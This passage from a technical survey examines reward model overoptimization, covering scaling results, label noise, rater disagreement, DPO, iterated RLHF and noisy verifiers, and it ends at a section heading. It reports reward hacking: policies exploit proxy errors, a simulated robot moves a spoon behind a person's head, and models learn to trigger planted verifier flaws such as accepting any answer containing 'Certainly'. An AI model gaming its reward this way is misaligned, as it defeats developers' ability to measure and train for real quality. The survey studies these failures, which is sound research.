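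Policy size mattered less. Gao and colleagues compared a policy with 1.2 billion parameters to one with 6 billion. The larger policy started at a higher gold score and gained less from optimization, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence and had nearly the same gap between proxy and gold scores. Because they tested only two sizes, the result is weak evidence about much larger policies.

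Gao and colleagues did their main reinforcement learning runs without a KL penalty. Adding one raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence but did not measurably raise the gold score. The penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on their training settings. It is compatible with the language-model result of Laidlaw and colleagues, in which a KL penalty prevented a large fall, because stopping early would also prevent one.

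### Good index values are not enough

The task in this experiment was to write responses that the gold model scores highly. The labels were perfectly consistent, and each took a quick computation and was available immediately. The task would rank among the best on rater agreement, cost ratio and resolution delay, yet optimization still lowered the gold reward. Good values on these three measures are therefore not enough to prevent overoptimization.

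As in Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic experiment, the results varied although the task stayed the same. Here the height of the peak and the later fall depended strongly on the proxy's size and the amount of data, neither of which the three measures capture.

One reasonable objection is that a developer who can check outputs immediately and at low cost can score every output with the gold model and doesn't need a proxy. Overoptimization appeared only because the researchers kept the gold model out of training. For the cost ratio and the resolution delay, the experiment therefore shows only that good values don't prevent overoptimization when a developer trains on a learned proxy anyway. The conclusion about rater agreement is stronger, because human raters who always agreed would still be too slow to score every output in training. The developer would still need a reward model, which could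 be overoptimized in the same way.

### Can a gold model stand in for people?

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their synthetic setup leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people actually want, as when raters choose an answer that merely looks right. Such a mismatch would be an additional source of failure, so leaving it out does not weaken the conclusion that consistent labels are not enough to prevent overoptimization.

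The gold model and the proxies shared an architecture and similar initial training, so a proxy may learn the gold model's preferences more easily than a person's. In that case the experiment understates overoptimization. But it could also overstate it, because the gold model is itself learned and may score strange outputs unreliably. Part of the measured fall in its scores could then be its own error, and the synthetic results alone cannot rule this out.

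Experiments with people make it less likely that that explanation is complete. Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpacaFarm*, compared training on human preference labels with training on labels from language models. Overoptimization appeared with the human labels. It also appeared with a simulated group of 13 annotators, each a different combination of language model and prompt, when the researchers flipped 25% of the group's labels at random. It did not appear when GPT-4 supplied all the labels using a single prompt. GPT-4's labels matched human labels 65% of the time, about as often as the human annotators matched each other (66%).

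This last comparison doesn't isolate the effect of noise on overoptimization, because the simulated group differed from the single GPT-4 annotator in its members' varied preferences as well as their random errors. It also can't show that disagreement is necessary for overoptimization, because Gao and colleagues observed overoptimization without any disagreement.

The original gold-model experiment can't show whether low agreement makes overoptimization worse. Gao and colleagues tried sampling labels according to the gold model's confidence, but the results were noisier, so they went back to fixed labels. Coste and colleagues later ran the same kind of experiment with 25% of the labels flipped.

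Aouad and colleagues also tested noisy labels by drawing each one from the Bradley–Terry model, which changed 33.6% of them. Two raters who labeled pairs independently in this way would agree on 55% to 66% of them, depending on how the errors were spread across the pairs. The peak gold reward still grew roughly as the square root of log M, though the fit was a little looser. Aouad and colleagues suggest that more comparisons are needed before the noise averages out. Their fits don't cover how far the gold reward falls after the peak, so they don't show whether disagreement makes that fall larger.

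### Training without a separate reward model

Since the proxy's errors drive the decline, removing the separate proxy might seem to be a solution. Direct alignment algorithms do this by adjusting the policy straight from preference comparisons. The best known is direct preference optimization (DPO). It treats the following quantity as the reward for response y to prompt x:

β log[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)],

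where π is the policy in training, π₀ is the starting policy and β controls how strongly training discourages changes. Training increases this quantity for the preferred response relative to the rejected one. The policy thus contains an implicit reward model.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found the same rise and fall with these methods. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two related algorithms, IPO and SLiC, with seven values of β. Instead of a gold reward, they measured how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to the one in the dataset. This rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. When β let the model change a lot, the best results often came within the first quarter of a single pass through the data.

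The smallest model's performance began to decline almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no decline with IPO. The reinforcement learning formula of Gao and colleagues fitted the results with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. A quadratic in d, the square root of the KL divergence, fitted about as well as their formula, so the data don't clearly favor the logarithmic form. Discouraging long summaries did not eliminate overoptimization.

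Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to the fact that the comparisons don't fully determine the policy. Suppose there are three possible responses, A, B and C, all equally likely at the start. One label prefers A to B, another prefers B to A, and C never appears in the data. DPO's training loss is lowest whenever A and B are equally likely. This is true of a policy that picks A and B half the time each, and also of one that always picks C.

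Here the conflicting labels allow probability to move to an unseen response, but a second experiment shows that this can happen without conflict. Rafailov and colleagues trained a small neural network on a single preference between two sequences, so no labels could disagree. All three algorithms still gave substantial probability to sequences outside the data. Disagreement can leave a policy less constrained, but a finite set of consistent comparisons also leaves most possible outputs unjudged.

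### Collecting new labels between rounds

Another remedy is to collect labels on the outputs that optimization has produced, train a new reward model on them, and optimize again. Gao and colleagues used their reinforcement learning formula to predict the benefit. If k equal rounds cover a total distance d, the final gold score should be higher than after a single round by

b d log k.

With b = 0.25 and d = 10, two rounds would add 1.7, four 3.5 and eight 5.2, so each doubling of the number of rounds adds about 1.7. The prediction assumes that a and b stay the same from round to round and that the distances covered in each round add up. It implies that repeated rounds reduce only the damage associated with b and leave the regressional part unchanged.

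*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested repeated training over four rounds. A gold model with 7 billion parameters supplied the labels, the policy had 410 million parameters and the proxies had 70 or 160 million. Each round added preferences on the policy's latest responses to 1,000 instructions. Overoptimization shrank with each round but remained after the fourth, and the gains became small after about three.

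Training each new reward model on all the comparisons collected so far worked better than using only the latest ones or averaging the old and new reward models. Restarting the policy from its original version in every round was also safest. After the first round, the gold score turned negative once the KL divergence passed about 200. After four rounds with restarts, it stayed positive even at high divergence. Policies that continued from the previous round's result often failed to recover from earlier overoptimization, and their average gold score did not rise above zero in the third and fourth rounds.

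These results agree with the general prediction that each extra round helps less than the one before, but they are not a test of the formula. Pooling the data improved the reward model in each round, so the coefficients probably changed, and because the policy was restarted, the distances did not accumulate across rounds.

### Reward models that write out a verdict

Newer reward models are often language models that read two responses and write which one is better, sometimes after reasoning. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, studied such judges in creative writing. They trained a 32-billion-parameter gold judge on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories, counting the story with more votes as the better one. The gold judge then labeled about 22,000 pairs to train smaller judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. These smaller judges compared new pairs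 of stories from a policy, and online DPO trained the policy on their verdicts.

The researchers measured quality by Elo rating, a score calculated from wins and losses in pairwise comparisons, with the gold judge deciding each one. When they trained a 4-billion-parameter policy against a reasoning judge of the same size, the policy's rating peaked at 803 and then dropped to 501 by step 460. Using an untrained version of the judge instead gave a policy rated 542 at that step, even though the untrained judge had matched the gold judge's labels only 60% of the time, compared with 83% for the trained one.

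Policies usually reached higher peak ratings when the judge gave a verdict without reasoning. The best rating with a trained 4-billion-parameter judge of this kind was 961, compared with 476 with the untrained version. Making these judges larger kept improving the policy even after they exceeded its size, which extends the earlier finding that larger proxies help.

All the smaller judges learned from the labels of one fixed gold judge, so differences in taste between human raters can't explain why a policy's gold rating fell while it trained on a smaller judge's verdicts. It is less certain that human readers would also have seen the stories get worse. The gold judge matched Reddit votes on 79% of held-out pairs of human-written stories, but Raychev and colleagues did not establish how well it matches people on stories written by optimized policies. A limited follow-up with a different learned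 judge was inconclusive.

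## Noise and disagreement in human preference labels

Overoptimization occurs even when labels are perfectly consistent, but disagreement between raters might make it worse. An agreement rate doesn't show why raters differ. One may have made a mistake, they may want different things, or the two responses may be about equally good. These causes affect training differently, and some of the most damaging errors produce no disagreement.

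### Flipping a quarter of the labels

Coste and colleagues compared proxy reward models trained with and without label noise, which the original gold-model experiment had not done. A gold model with 7 billion parameters labeled pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts. The researchers trained some proxy models on these labels and others on the same labels with 25% flipped at random, keeping everything else the same. They then optimized a policy with 1.4 billion parameters against each proxy, using best-of-n selection with n up to 12,500 and, separately, reinforcement learning.

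With clean labels, they found overoptimization hard to observe under best-of-n selection, so they used the flipped labels to reproduce the curves of Gao and colleagues. They attribute the difficulty to their limited range of n. Gao's team went up to 60,000, so clean labels might also have produced a downturn at a larger n, and the flips may only have made it appear sooner. In reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, overoptimization appeared with both clean and flipped labels.

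The effect of the flips is clearer in ensembles. Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds and averaged their scores. Under best-of-n selection, optimizing this average led to overoptimization with flipped labels but not with clean ones. Using the lowest of the five scores, or subtracting a penalty for the variance among them, prevented overoptimization in both cases. In reinforcement learning, the five models disagreed much more from the start when the labels were noisy, and the variance grew about 2.5-fold as the policy optimized their average. This suggests that the policy moved toward outputs that some of the models overrated.

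Even without label noise, the random seed affected whether a model overoptimized. Among the models trained on the same clean labels, the one with the highest loss on held-out comparisons did not overoptimize, while others with lower losses did. The task and the raters were the same for all of these models.

The effect of the flips differs from that of the independent normal noise in the earlier calculation, which reduced the gain from selection but never caused a fall. That noise went directly into each output's score, whereas flipped labels reach the policy only through the reward model. Training averages out the flips for kinds of output that appear in many comparisons, but not for kinds that appear in few. The size of the error therefore depends on the output, and the example from Kwa and colleagues showed that stronger selection can reduce quality when this is the case.

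### Why accuracy stays high

A developer who checks only a reward model's accuracy may miss the damage from wrong labels. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) flipped labels in four public preference datasets and trained reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. They report that accuracy on held-out comparisons hardly changed until 30–40% of the labels were wrong, but that the models' predicted probabilities moved toward 50% at much lower error rates.

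The Bradley–Terry model explains this pattern. If every label prefers response A to response B, training pushes the predicted probability that A wins toward 1. If a random share ε of the labels is flipped, the best prediction is 1 − ε. With 30% of labels flipped, the best prediction is 70%, or a reward difference of 0.85 units. With 40% flipped, it is 60%, or 0.41 units. A still scores higher than B, so accuracy stays the same, but the margin is smaller and other errors can more easily outweigh it.

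The reported robustness is somewhat overstated. With 30% of labels flipped, the models kept between 79% and 95% of their original accuracy. A model that started at 70% accuracy and kept 79% of it would be right 55% of the time, only slightly better than guessing. The worst result came from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness, which may already contain many errors. If a quarter of its labels were wrong to begin with, randomly flipping 30% would leave 40% wrong.

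More data can compensate for random labeling errors, but the amount needed rises steeply with the error rate. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, prove guarantees for direct preference optimization and related methods. When the preferred and rejected cases are hard to separate, the number of comparisons needed for these guarantees grows at least in proportion to 1/(1 − 2ε)², where ε is the error rate, ignoring logarithmic factors. Compared with error-free labels, this factor is 4 times as large at an error rate of 25%, 25 times at 40%, and 100 times at 45%.

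When raters err independently and both verdicts are equally common, Cohen's kappa also equals (1 − 2ε)², so multiplying the number of comparisons by kappa gives the equivalent number of clean ones. With 25% of labels flipped, kappa is 0.25, and the 46,000 comparisons in the ensemble experiment would be equivalent to about 11,500 clean ones. If the peak gain followed the square-root law of Aouad and colleagues exactly, this reduction in effective data would lower the peak by only about 7%. The law does not cover the fall after the peak.

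The harm from flipped labels also depends on the model. Im and Li trained language models on preference data for two behaviors, with 0 to 50% of the labels flipped. They measured the distance between each model's internal representations of positive and negative examples. For an 8-billion-parameter model, this distance was 18.3 for one behavior and 5.1 for the other, and accuracy began to fall at a lower flip rate for the second. A 3-billion-parameter model had smaller distances and was less robust to noise for both behaviors.

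None of these experiments measured what happens when a policy optimizes the learned reward. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) measured this in simulated robot control in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. They generated pairs of robot runs, labeled them using the true reward, trained a small network on the labels and then trained a policy on the network's scores. In one task, a robot had to feed a person with a spoon. With error-free labels, the learned reward ranked 97.6% of held-out pairs correctly, but the policy trained on it succeeded only 60% of the time, compared with 99% for a policy trained on the true reward. In nearly all the robot runs used to train the network, the spoon approached from the front. The network had learned to reward movement in that direction instead of closeness to the mouth, so the policy was rewarded for moving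 the spoon behind the person's head.

Tien and colleagues then simulated imperfect raters. In one version, raters chose according to the Bradley–Terry probabilities and mislabeled fewer than 3% of pairs, so two such raters would agree about 95% of the time or more. The learned reward was at least as accurate on held-out pairs as one trained on error-free labels, but the policy trained on it was much worse.

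The researchers also measured how far each learned reward was from the true one, using a distance that is zero when two rewards are equivalent for training. These are the results for a version of the feeding task in which the network also received irrelevant information:

| Labels | Distance on the training data | Distance on behavior during reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Error-free | 0.165 | 0.130 |
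| Noisy | 0.136 | 0.164 |

The reward learned from noisy labels was closer to the true reward on the data used to train it, but further from it on the behavior that optimization produced. With noisy labels, the policy also moved further from the training data in three of four comparisons, and slightly less far in the fourth. Increasing the training data from about 7,000 to 52,000 labeled comparisons seemed to make the policy worse, even though the share of wrong labels stayed about the same.

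A small amount of noise may matter so much because some behaviors are covered by only a few comparisons. Suppose only four comparisons in a large dataset distinguish closeness to the mouth from movement toward the back of the head. If each label has a 25% chance of being wrong, there is a 26% chance that at least two are wrong, leaving no majority for the correct rule. With 40 such comparisons, the chance that at least half are wrong is below 0.1%. Four comparisons hardly affect overall accuracy, but a policy that reaches the behavior they cover will depend on them. This explanation does not account for the harm from additional data. The results also come from small networks in simulated tasks, so the size of the effect may not carry over to language models.

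### Errors that follow a pattern

Random errors weaken the preference for the better response without reversing it. Errors tied to a property of the response can reverse it, even when raters agree more often than they would with random errors. Suppose the better response is longer in half of all pairs and shorter in the other half. In both cases below, raters judge independently and 30% of labels are wrong.

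| Where the errors fall | Rater agreement | What the labels favor |
|---|---|---|
| Equally on all pairs | 58% | The better response in every kind of pair |
| On 60% of judgments when the better response is shorter, never otherwise | 76% | The longer response in every kind of pair |

Ranking these two cases by agreement would put them in the wrong order. With enough data, a reward model could learn the correct preference in the case with 58% agreement, but in the case with 76% agreement, more data would only strengthen its preference for length.

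It is hard to tell from a dataset how many of its labels are wrong. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF, each with the data in a different order. On average, the models scored the rejected response higher in about 25% of the training pairs, even though they had been trained on those labels. GPT-4's labels matched the dataset's in only 16% of the 500 validation pairs where the models scored the rejected response higher by the widest margins, and in 96% of the 500 where they scored the chosen response higher by the widest margins.

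Reward models trained only on the 20% of pairs whose labels most strongly contradicted the ten models' scores did worse than guessing on the validation set. Reversing those labels made the labels useful for training, so the ten models had evidently identified many that contradict the general pattern in the data. But the method misses errors that the reward models learn. If raters consistently favored longer responses, the models would learn that preference too, and their scores would agree with the mistaken labels. The method also can't distinguish a mistake from an unusual taste.

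Another estimate for the same dataset is much higher. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) used an automatic tool to flag suspicious labels in five public datasets. It flagged 39% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 48% in SHP (preferences between Reddit responses), but only 1–6% in the other three. These figures are unlikely to be error rates, because if 48% of labels were wrong at random, learning from them would take roughly 500 times as much data as learning from clean ones.

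The way the tool uses comparisons may explain part of the difference. Pan and colleagues train reward models to rate single responses, but in a dataset of comparisons, the rejected response in one pair can be better than the preferred response in another. A good response's "rejected" label might then look wrong even though the comparison was correct. The three datasets with low figures have ratings for individual responses.

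Pan and colleagues also show that handling label noise can improve the trained policy. They injected wrong labels into a safety dataset, then trained one reward model normally and another with a method that excludes suspicious labels. After reinforcement learning, the policy trained with the second reward model scored higher on all three safety benchmarks. With one base model, the scores were 0.745 versus 0.727, 0.268 versus 0.217, and 0.684 versus 0.658. They attribute the lower scores to reward hacking, but they did not track the gold reward during training, so a weaker signal from the first reward model could also explain the result.

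### What raters disagree about

Treating disagreement as noise assumes there is a correct answer that at least one rater missed. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined two datasets in which several people had judged each pair of responses. Raters disagreed about which response was better in 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, not counting pairs on which all the preferences were slight. They sorted samples of these disagreements into ten categories of causes. A disagreement could have several causes, so the category percentages add up to more than 100.

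| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt allows several interpretations | 20% | 22% |
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| Whether the model is capable of the task | 4% | 4% |
| Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
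| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Factual errors and defective outputs | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual preferences, and less of it from errors in the responses. The samples were small, and the researchers agreed only moderately on the categories, with a kappa of about 0.6. Still, length and detail were the most common source of disagreement in both datasets by a clear margin, which supports the conclusion because preferring a short answer is not a mistake.

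Differences in taste and random mistakes can produce the same agreement rate. Suppose 60% of users prefer detailed answers, 40% prefer short ones, and nobody makes mistakes. Two randomly chosen raters will agree 52% of the time. If everyone prefers detailed answers but mistakenly chooses the short one 40% of the time, two raters will also agree 52% of the time. In both cases, 60% of the labels favor the detailed answer, so a reward model trained on one label per pair can't distinguish the two cases.

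Suppose the gold reward is users' average satisfaction. If the 60% who like detail each gain one point from a detailed answer and the other 40% each lose three, average satisfaction falls by 0.6 points when the policy switches to detailed answers. The proxy reward still rises, because comparisons record which answer a person prefers but usually not how much it matters to them. Honest, careful raters can therefore produce a systematic error that can't be detected in any individual label. Collecting more labels reduces the reward model's statistical uncertainty without correcting this error.

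Standard reward models don't mark pairs that raters disagree on as uncertain. Zhang and colleagues trained Bradley–Terry models on the majority verdict for each pair. On MultiPref, the models gave their favored response an average probability of 79% when no rater opposed the majority, 80% when raters disagreed, and 82% when raters had strong preferences in opposite directions. On HelpSteer2, the corresponding averages were 75%, 72% and 73%.

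Training on every individual verdict should help in principle, because a split vote supplies labels in both directions. On MultiPref, it lowered the model's confidence to 67% on agreed pairs and 66% on disputed ones, without separating the two. With a few hundred test pairs, small differences between these figures mean little, but there is no sign that either model was suitably less confident on disputed pairs. Zhang and colleagues identified disputed pairs considerably better with a reward model that predicts a distribution of scores for each response.

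### Agreement depends on which outputs people compare

An agreement rate also reflects how close in quality the compared outputs are. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023) illustrates this with a dataset of summary comparisons, in which one pair of summaries split 22 votes equally and another received a unanimous verdict. The researchers who built the dataset agreed with each other about 65% of the time when comparing two summaries from the same policy, and about 80% of the time when comparing a model's summary with one written by a person. Agreement rose to about 95% after they discussed the comparisons.

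Rater agreement can vary within a single task, which makes it hard to rank tasks by agreement. If one team compares a weak model's outputs with expert work and another compares two outputs from a strong model, their agreement rates will differ even if their raters are equally reliable. Agreement can also fall during training because a policy's outputs become more similar in quality. A fair ranking would require pairs with comparable quality gaps on each task, which is difficult to arrange without already knowing the quality of the outputs.

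Training a reward model on comparisons with a range of agreement levels can work better than using only those with high agreement. Gooding and Mansoor trained a reward model on each of four sets of 2,000 comparisons. The low-agreement set gave by far the worst accuracy, but a set with mixed agreement levels gave better accuracy than the high-agreement set. They suggest that the model learned from the mixed set to judge both easy and difficult cases.

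The reward models also learned different aspects of quality depending on which set they were trained on. When the researchers compared the models' scores with expert ratings of news summaries, the rank correlation for factual consistency was 0.75 with the high-agreement set and 0.35 with the mixed set. For relevance, it was 0.51 with the high-agreement set and 0.74 with the mixed set. They also report that a reward model trained on a range of agreement levels led to better summaries after reinforcement learning. Some of these differences may be due to chance, since there was only one reward model per set. Still, excluding disputed comparisons could remove the cases from which a reward model learns less obvious aspects of quality.

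The poor result for the low-agreement set fits what Wang and colleagues found on HH-RLHF. When they trained a new model on pairs for which their ten reward models had almost no preference, its accuracy stayed near 50%. Labels on near-ties carry little information, so a reward model trained only on them may lead to a failure to learn rather than overoptimization.

### Errors that raters share

A majority vote, like an average, reduces only the errors that raters don't have in common. Suppose that each rater is wrong 15% of the time. If their errors are independent, two raters agree 74.5% of the time. If they are always wrong on the same items, they agree 100% of the time. Taking a majority vote gives these error rates:

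| Number of raters | Independent errors | Identical errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 15% |
| 3 | 6.1% | 15% |
| 9 | 0.6% | 15% |

The independent errors that remain after the vote are still random, so a larger dataset would reduce their effect further. When raters all make the same error, it may follow a pattern that the reward model learns and the policy then exploits.

Real raters and AI judges fall somewhere between these extremes. If every pair of raters has errors with correlation ρ, averaging n raters reduces the variance of the error as much as averaging

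n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.44, this is about two. Adding more judges at the same correlation could never raise it above 2.3. A panel of AI judges may therefore look like strong independent confirmation when it is not, for instance if the judges learned from similar data.

The same problem limits ensembles of reward models. Coste and colleagues combined five models that had all trained on the same labels, including the flipped ones. Variance in their scores shows where the models learned different things from those labels, but neither the variance nor the lowest score can reveal a mistake that all five learned.

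Detecting errors that raters share requires comparing their labels with something outside the group, such as verified answers or labels from raters with different knowledge. Wang and colleagues cite about 63% agreement between Anthropic researchers and the company's crowd workers. Comparing groups in this way can expose a mistake that one group makes consistently, although it doesn't show which group is right.

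Raters can also agree because they all missed the same error. Zhang and colleagues found factual errors and other defects behind 14% of the disagreements in one dataset and 24% in the other. These counts can't include defects that every rater missed, because those caused no disagreement. Suppose two raters see a response with an invented fact, and each rejects it only after noticing the invention. If each has an independent 50% chance of noticing, they agree half the time. At 10% they agree 82% of the time, and at 1% they agree 98% of the time, nearly always because both accepted the response. Training that rewards acceptance favors the errors that raters are least likely to notice, so agreement can rise while the gold reward falls.

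## Random and systematic errors in automatic verifiers

An automatic verifier applies the same procedure to every output, so it can repeat a mistake as consistently as raters who all share it. A false positive is a wrong output that the verifier accepts, and a false negative is a correct output that it rejects. Youden's J, the share of correct outputs that the verifier accepts minus the share of wrong ones that it accepts, combines the two:

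J = true-positive rate − false-positive rate = 1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate.

J is 1 for a perfect verifier, 0 for one that accepts correct and wrong outputs equally often, and negative for one that accepts wrong outputs more often. J predicts whether training helps, and roughly how fast, if the errors are random, but J measured before training can be badly misleading if the errors depend on a property of the output.

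### How random errors weaken the learning signal

Suppose a verifier accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, so J is 0.6. A correct answer then earns 0.9 on average and a wrong one earns 0.3, a gap of 0.6, compared with 1 for a perfect verifier. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* that, in general, a wrong answer's average reward is the false-positive rate and a correct answer's is that rate plus J. Subtracting the group's mean reward removes the part common to all answers, leaving J times the signal from a perfect verifier.

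In a group of eight answers with two correct, this verifier accepts an average of 1.8 correct answers and 1.8 wrong ones. Half of the accepted answers are wrong, but training still favors correct answers because each is three times as likely to be accepted. Dividing by the standard deviation changes the size of the effect. Correct answers end up 2.31 above wrong ones with a perfect verifier and about 1.21 above with this one, so the signal is 52% as strong. It would be 61% as strong if half of the answers were correct.

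Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, turn this into a prediction about the whole course of training. If p is the share of wrong answers that the policy gives to a problem, their simplest model is

dp/dt = −η (J/σ) p²(1 − p)²,

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the verifier's rewards. Everything on the right except J is positive, so the sign of J determines the direction. Above zero, wrong answers die out. At zero, the policy only drifts. Below zero, wrong answers take over. Rad and colleagues call this a phase transition, because the final result switches from one extreme to the other as J crosses zero.

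As long as J is positive, the model predicts that noise changes only how long training takes. For the verifier with J = 0.6, the equation implies that training takes about 1.7 times as many steps as with a perfect verifier to go from 20% to 80% correct, and more than three times as many to go from 80% to 99%. The slowdown is greater in the second range because random rejections of correct answers still add noise when hardly any wrong answers are left.

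The prediction holds only if the policy sometimes produces a correct answer, since otherwise there is nothing to reinforce, and if there is no KL penalty. With a penalty, training settles where the effects of the reward and the penalty balance. A smaller J moves that point closer to the starting policy, so noise lowers the final quality as well as the speed of training.

Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to write Python programs. They ran each program through unit tests and then flipped the verdicts at random. The model solved 12.8% of 594 validation problems before training, and these are the averages of five runs after 1,410 training steps:

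| False-positive rate | False-negative rate | J | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.16% |

The results changed in the predicted direction. The drop to nearly zero at J = −0.1 may be partly due to the setup, because programs that ran past the length limit earned no reward, which would have lowered J further. The claim that noise doesn't affect the final result remains untested, since the noisy runs were still behind when training stopped.

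### Why studies of noise seem to disagree

Gupta and Joshi argue that *An Imperfect Verifier Is Good Enough* (2026) concerns random flips, while *Noisy Data Is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) concerns wrong labels that match the model's own mistakes. This difference could explain why the two titles seem to contradict each other.

Their survey reports that training can tolerate many random flips. Lv and colleagues (2025) reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, which makes J equal to 0.2 on average. A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters still improved from 5% to 72% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, compared with 76% without noise. The policy can't distinguish the questions with reversed rewards from the rest, so the opposing updates partly cancel and the correct rewards, which are the majority, determine the overall direction of training.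 In the first of the two papers, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye found that flipping the verdicts on up to 15% of whole groups lowered scores by at most 2 points, while flipping 10% of individual verdicts lowered them by 3.0 to 4.7 points.

In the second paper, Zhu and Kang replaced correct reference answers with wrong ones. Suppose the right answer is 12 and the policy often answers 14 by mistake. If the answer key lists 7, the verifier rejects nearly everything and leaves little training signal, but if it lists 14, training reinforces the mistake. According to Gupta and Joshi, Zhu and Kang took the wrong answers from the model itself, and the loss grew from 1.5 points with 10% wrong labels to 9.8 points when all labels were supposedly wrong. Egashira and colleagues, however, say the wrong answers came from another language model.

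The results conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. Reversing 40% of the rewards lowered the score of Lv's model by about 4 points, which is between the losses Zhu and Kang found with 10% and 100% wrong labels, although the models and tests differed. The result with all labels wrong is hard to explain with J alone. If the verifier never accepted a correct answer, J could not be positive, and accuracy should not have improved. It may have improved partly because 16.4% of the "wrong" labels turned out to be correct, and partly because the reasoning behind a plausible wrong answer is often mostly sound.

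The starting model and the training settings also matter. In the study by Lv and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% of rewards flipped, even though J was 0.4. In another study in the survey, random flips caused losses of 0.2 to 30.7 points. That study used a KL penalty and a fixed amount of training but left out clipping, a common limit on how much a single update can change the policy. Restoring clipping recovered about 6 points in a short test.

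### Correcting for known error rates

Developers who know a verifier's error rates can correct for random errors, and Cai and colleagues test two ways to do this. One, the backward correction, subtracts the false-positive rate from each reward and divides the result by J. With the verifier from the earlier example, an accepted answer gets (1 − 0.3)/0.6 = 1.17 and a rejected one gets −0.3/0.6 = −0.5. A correct answer then earns 0.9 × 1.17 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 1 on average, and a wrong one earns 0. When J is small, dividing by it makes individual rewards very large and training unstable.

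The forward correction needs only the false-negative rate. If that rate is 10%, an accepted answer gets a weight of 0.1 and a rejected one gets −0.9. Correct answers then average zero and wrong ones average −0.6, so training works by discouraging wrong answers. Both corrections must skip the usual normalization within groups, because subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation would cancel the backward correction completely.

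In one test, Cai and colleagues made false negatives depend on the answer's format. The verifier rejected 5% of correct answers in some formats and 45% in others, and it accepted 20% of wrong answers. Without correction, training lowered a small Qwen model's average score on six mathematics benchmarks from 20.3% to 17.6%. Training with the two corrections raised it to 31.2% and 31.9%. J does not predict the drop, because even in the formats with more false negatives, the verifier accepted 55% of correct answers and only 20% of wrong ones. The drop may depend on the training settings, since Egashira and colleagues describe this kind of correction as effectively a change in the learning rate.

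The benefit was smaller with a real rule-based checker. The forward correction, using a false-negative rate estimated during training, added 1.4 to 2.4 points for four models. Gupta and Joshi report that the forward correction failed on Zhu and Kang's labels even with the true noise rates. They also report that nobody has tested either correction against errors that a policy can learn to trigger.

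### Planting errors in an arithmetic checker

Egashira and colleagues included errors of that kind among those they planted in their arithmetic verifier. Each problem was a sum such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, with three to six terms. They trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, for 500 steps, with four answers to each of 64 new problems per step. An exact check supplied the gold reward throughout. They then tested the trained models on 500 new problems:

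| Planted error | Qwen: correct answers | OLMo: correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random 50% of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common formula notation | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the correct one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
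| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Before training, Qwen answered 20.6% of problems correctly and OLMo 16.2%. The random errors mostly slowed learning, though OLMo finished well below its clean result when the verifier rejected half of its correct answers. Both random errors in the table have a J of 0.5. False positives harmed Qwen more, as in the programming experiment, but false negatives harmed OLMo more, so neither kind is always worse at equal J.

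Systematic false negatives did little lasting damage because the policy could learn to avoid them. In an extreme case, the verifier rejected every answer in English. Nearly all correct answers failed at first, so J started close to zero. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repeated English words that confused the language detector. Both models then improved at arithmetic, but later than usual.

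Systematic false positives led to plateaus or collapse because the policy learned to produce the wrong answers that the verifier accepted. The verifier that accepted approximate answers was passing almost every wrong answer by about step 50, which left little signal to learn from.

A policy at a plateau can still have most of its ability. After training with the "Certainly" error, Qwen was less reliable than it could have been, but it still gave at least one correct answer in 16 attempts on 90% of problems, almost the same as after clean training. After training with the "python" error, it did so on only 4% of problems, down from 86% before any training, so it had almost entirely lost the ability to solve the task.

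The results were similar across three random seeds, with two other training algorithms, and with a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model. But these experiments used planted errors in a single arithmetic task. Real verifiers may have several errors whose effects interact.

### Why one word causes a plateau and another a collapse

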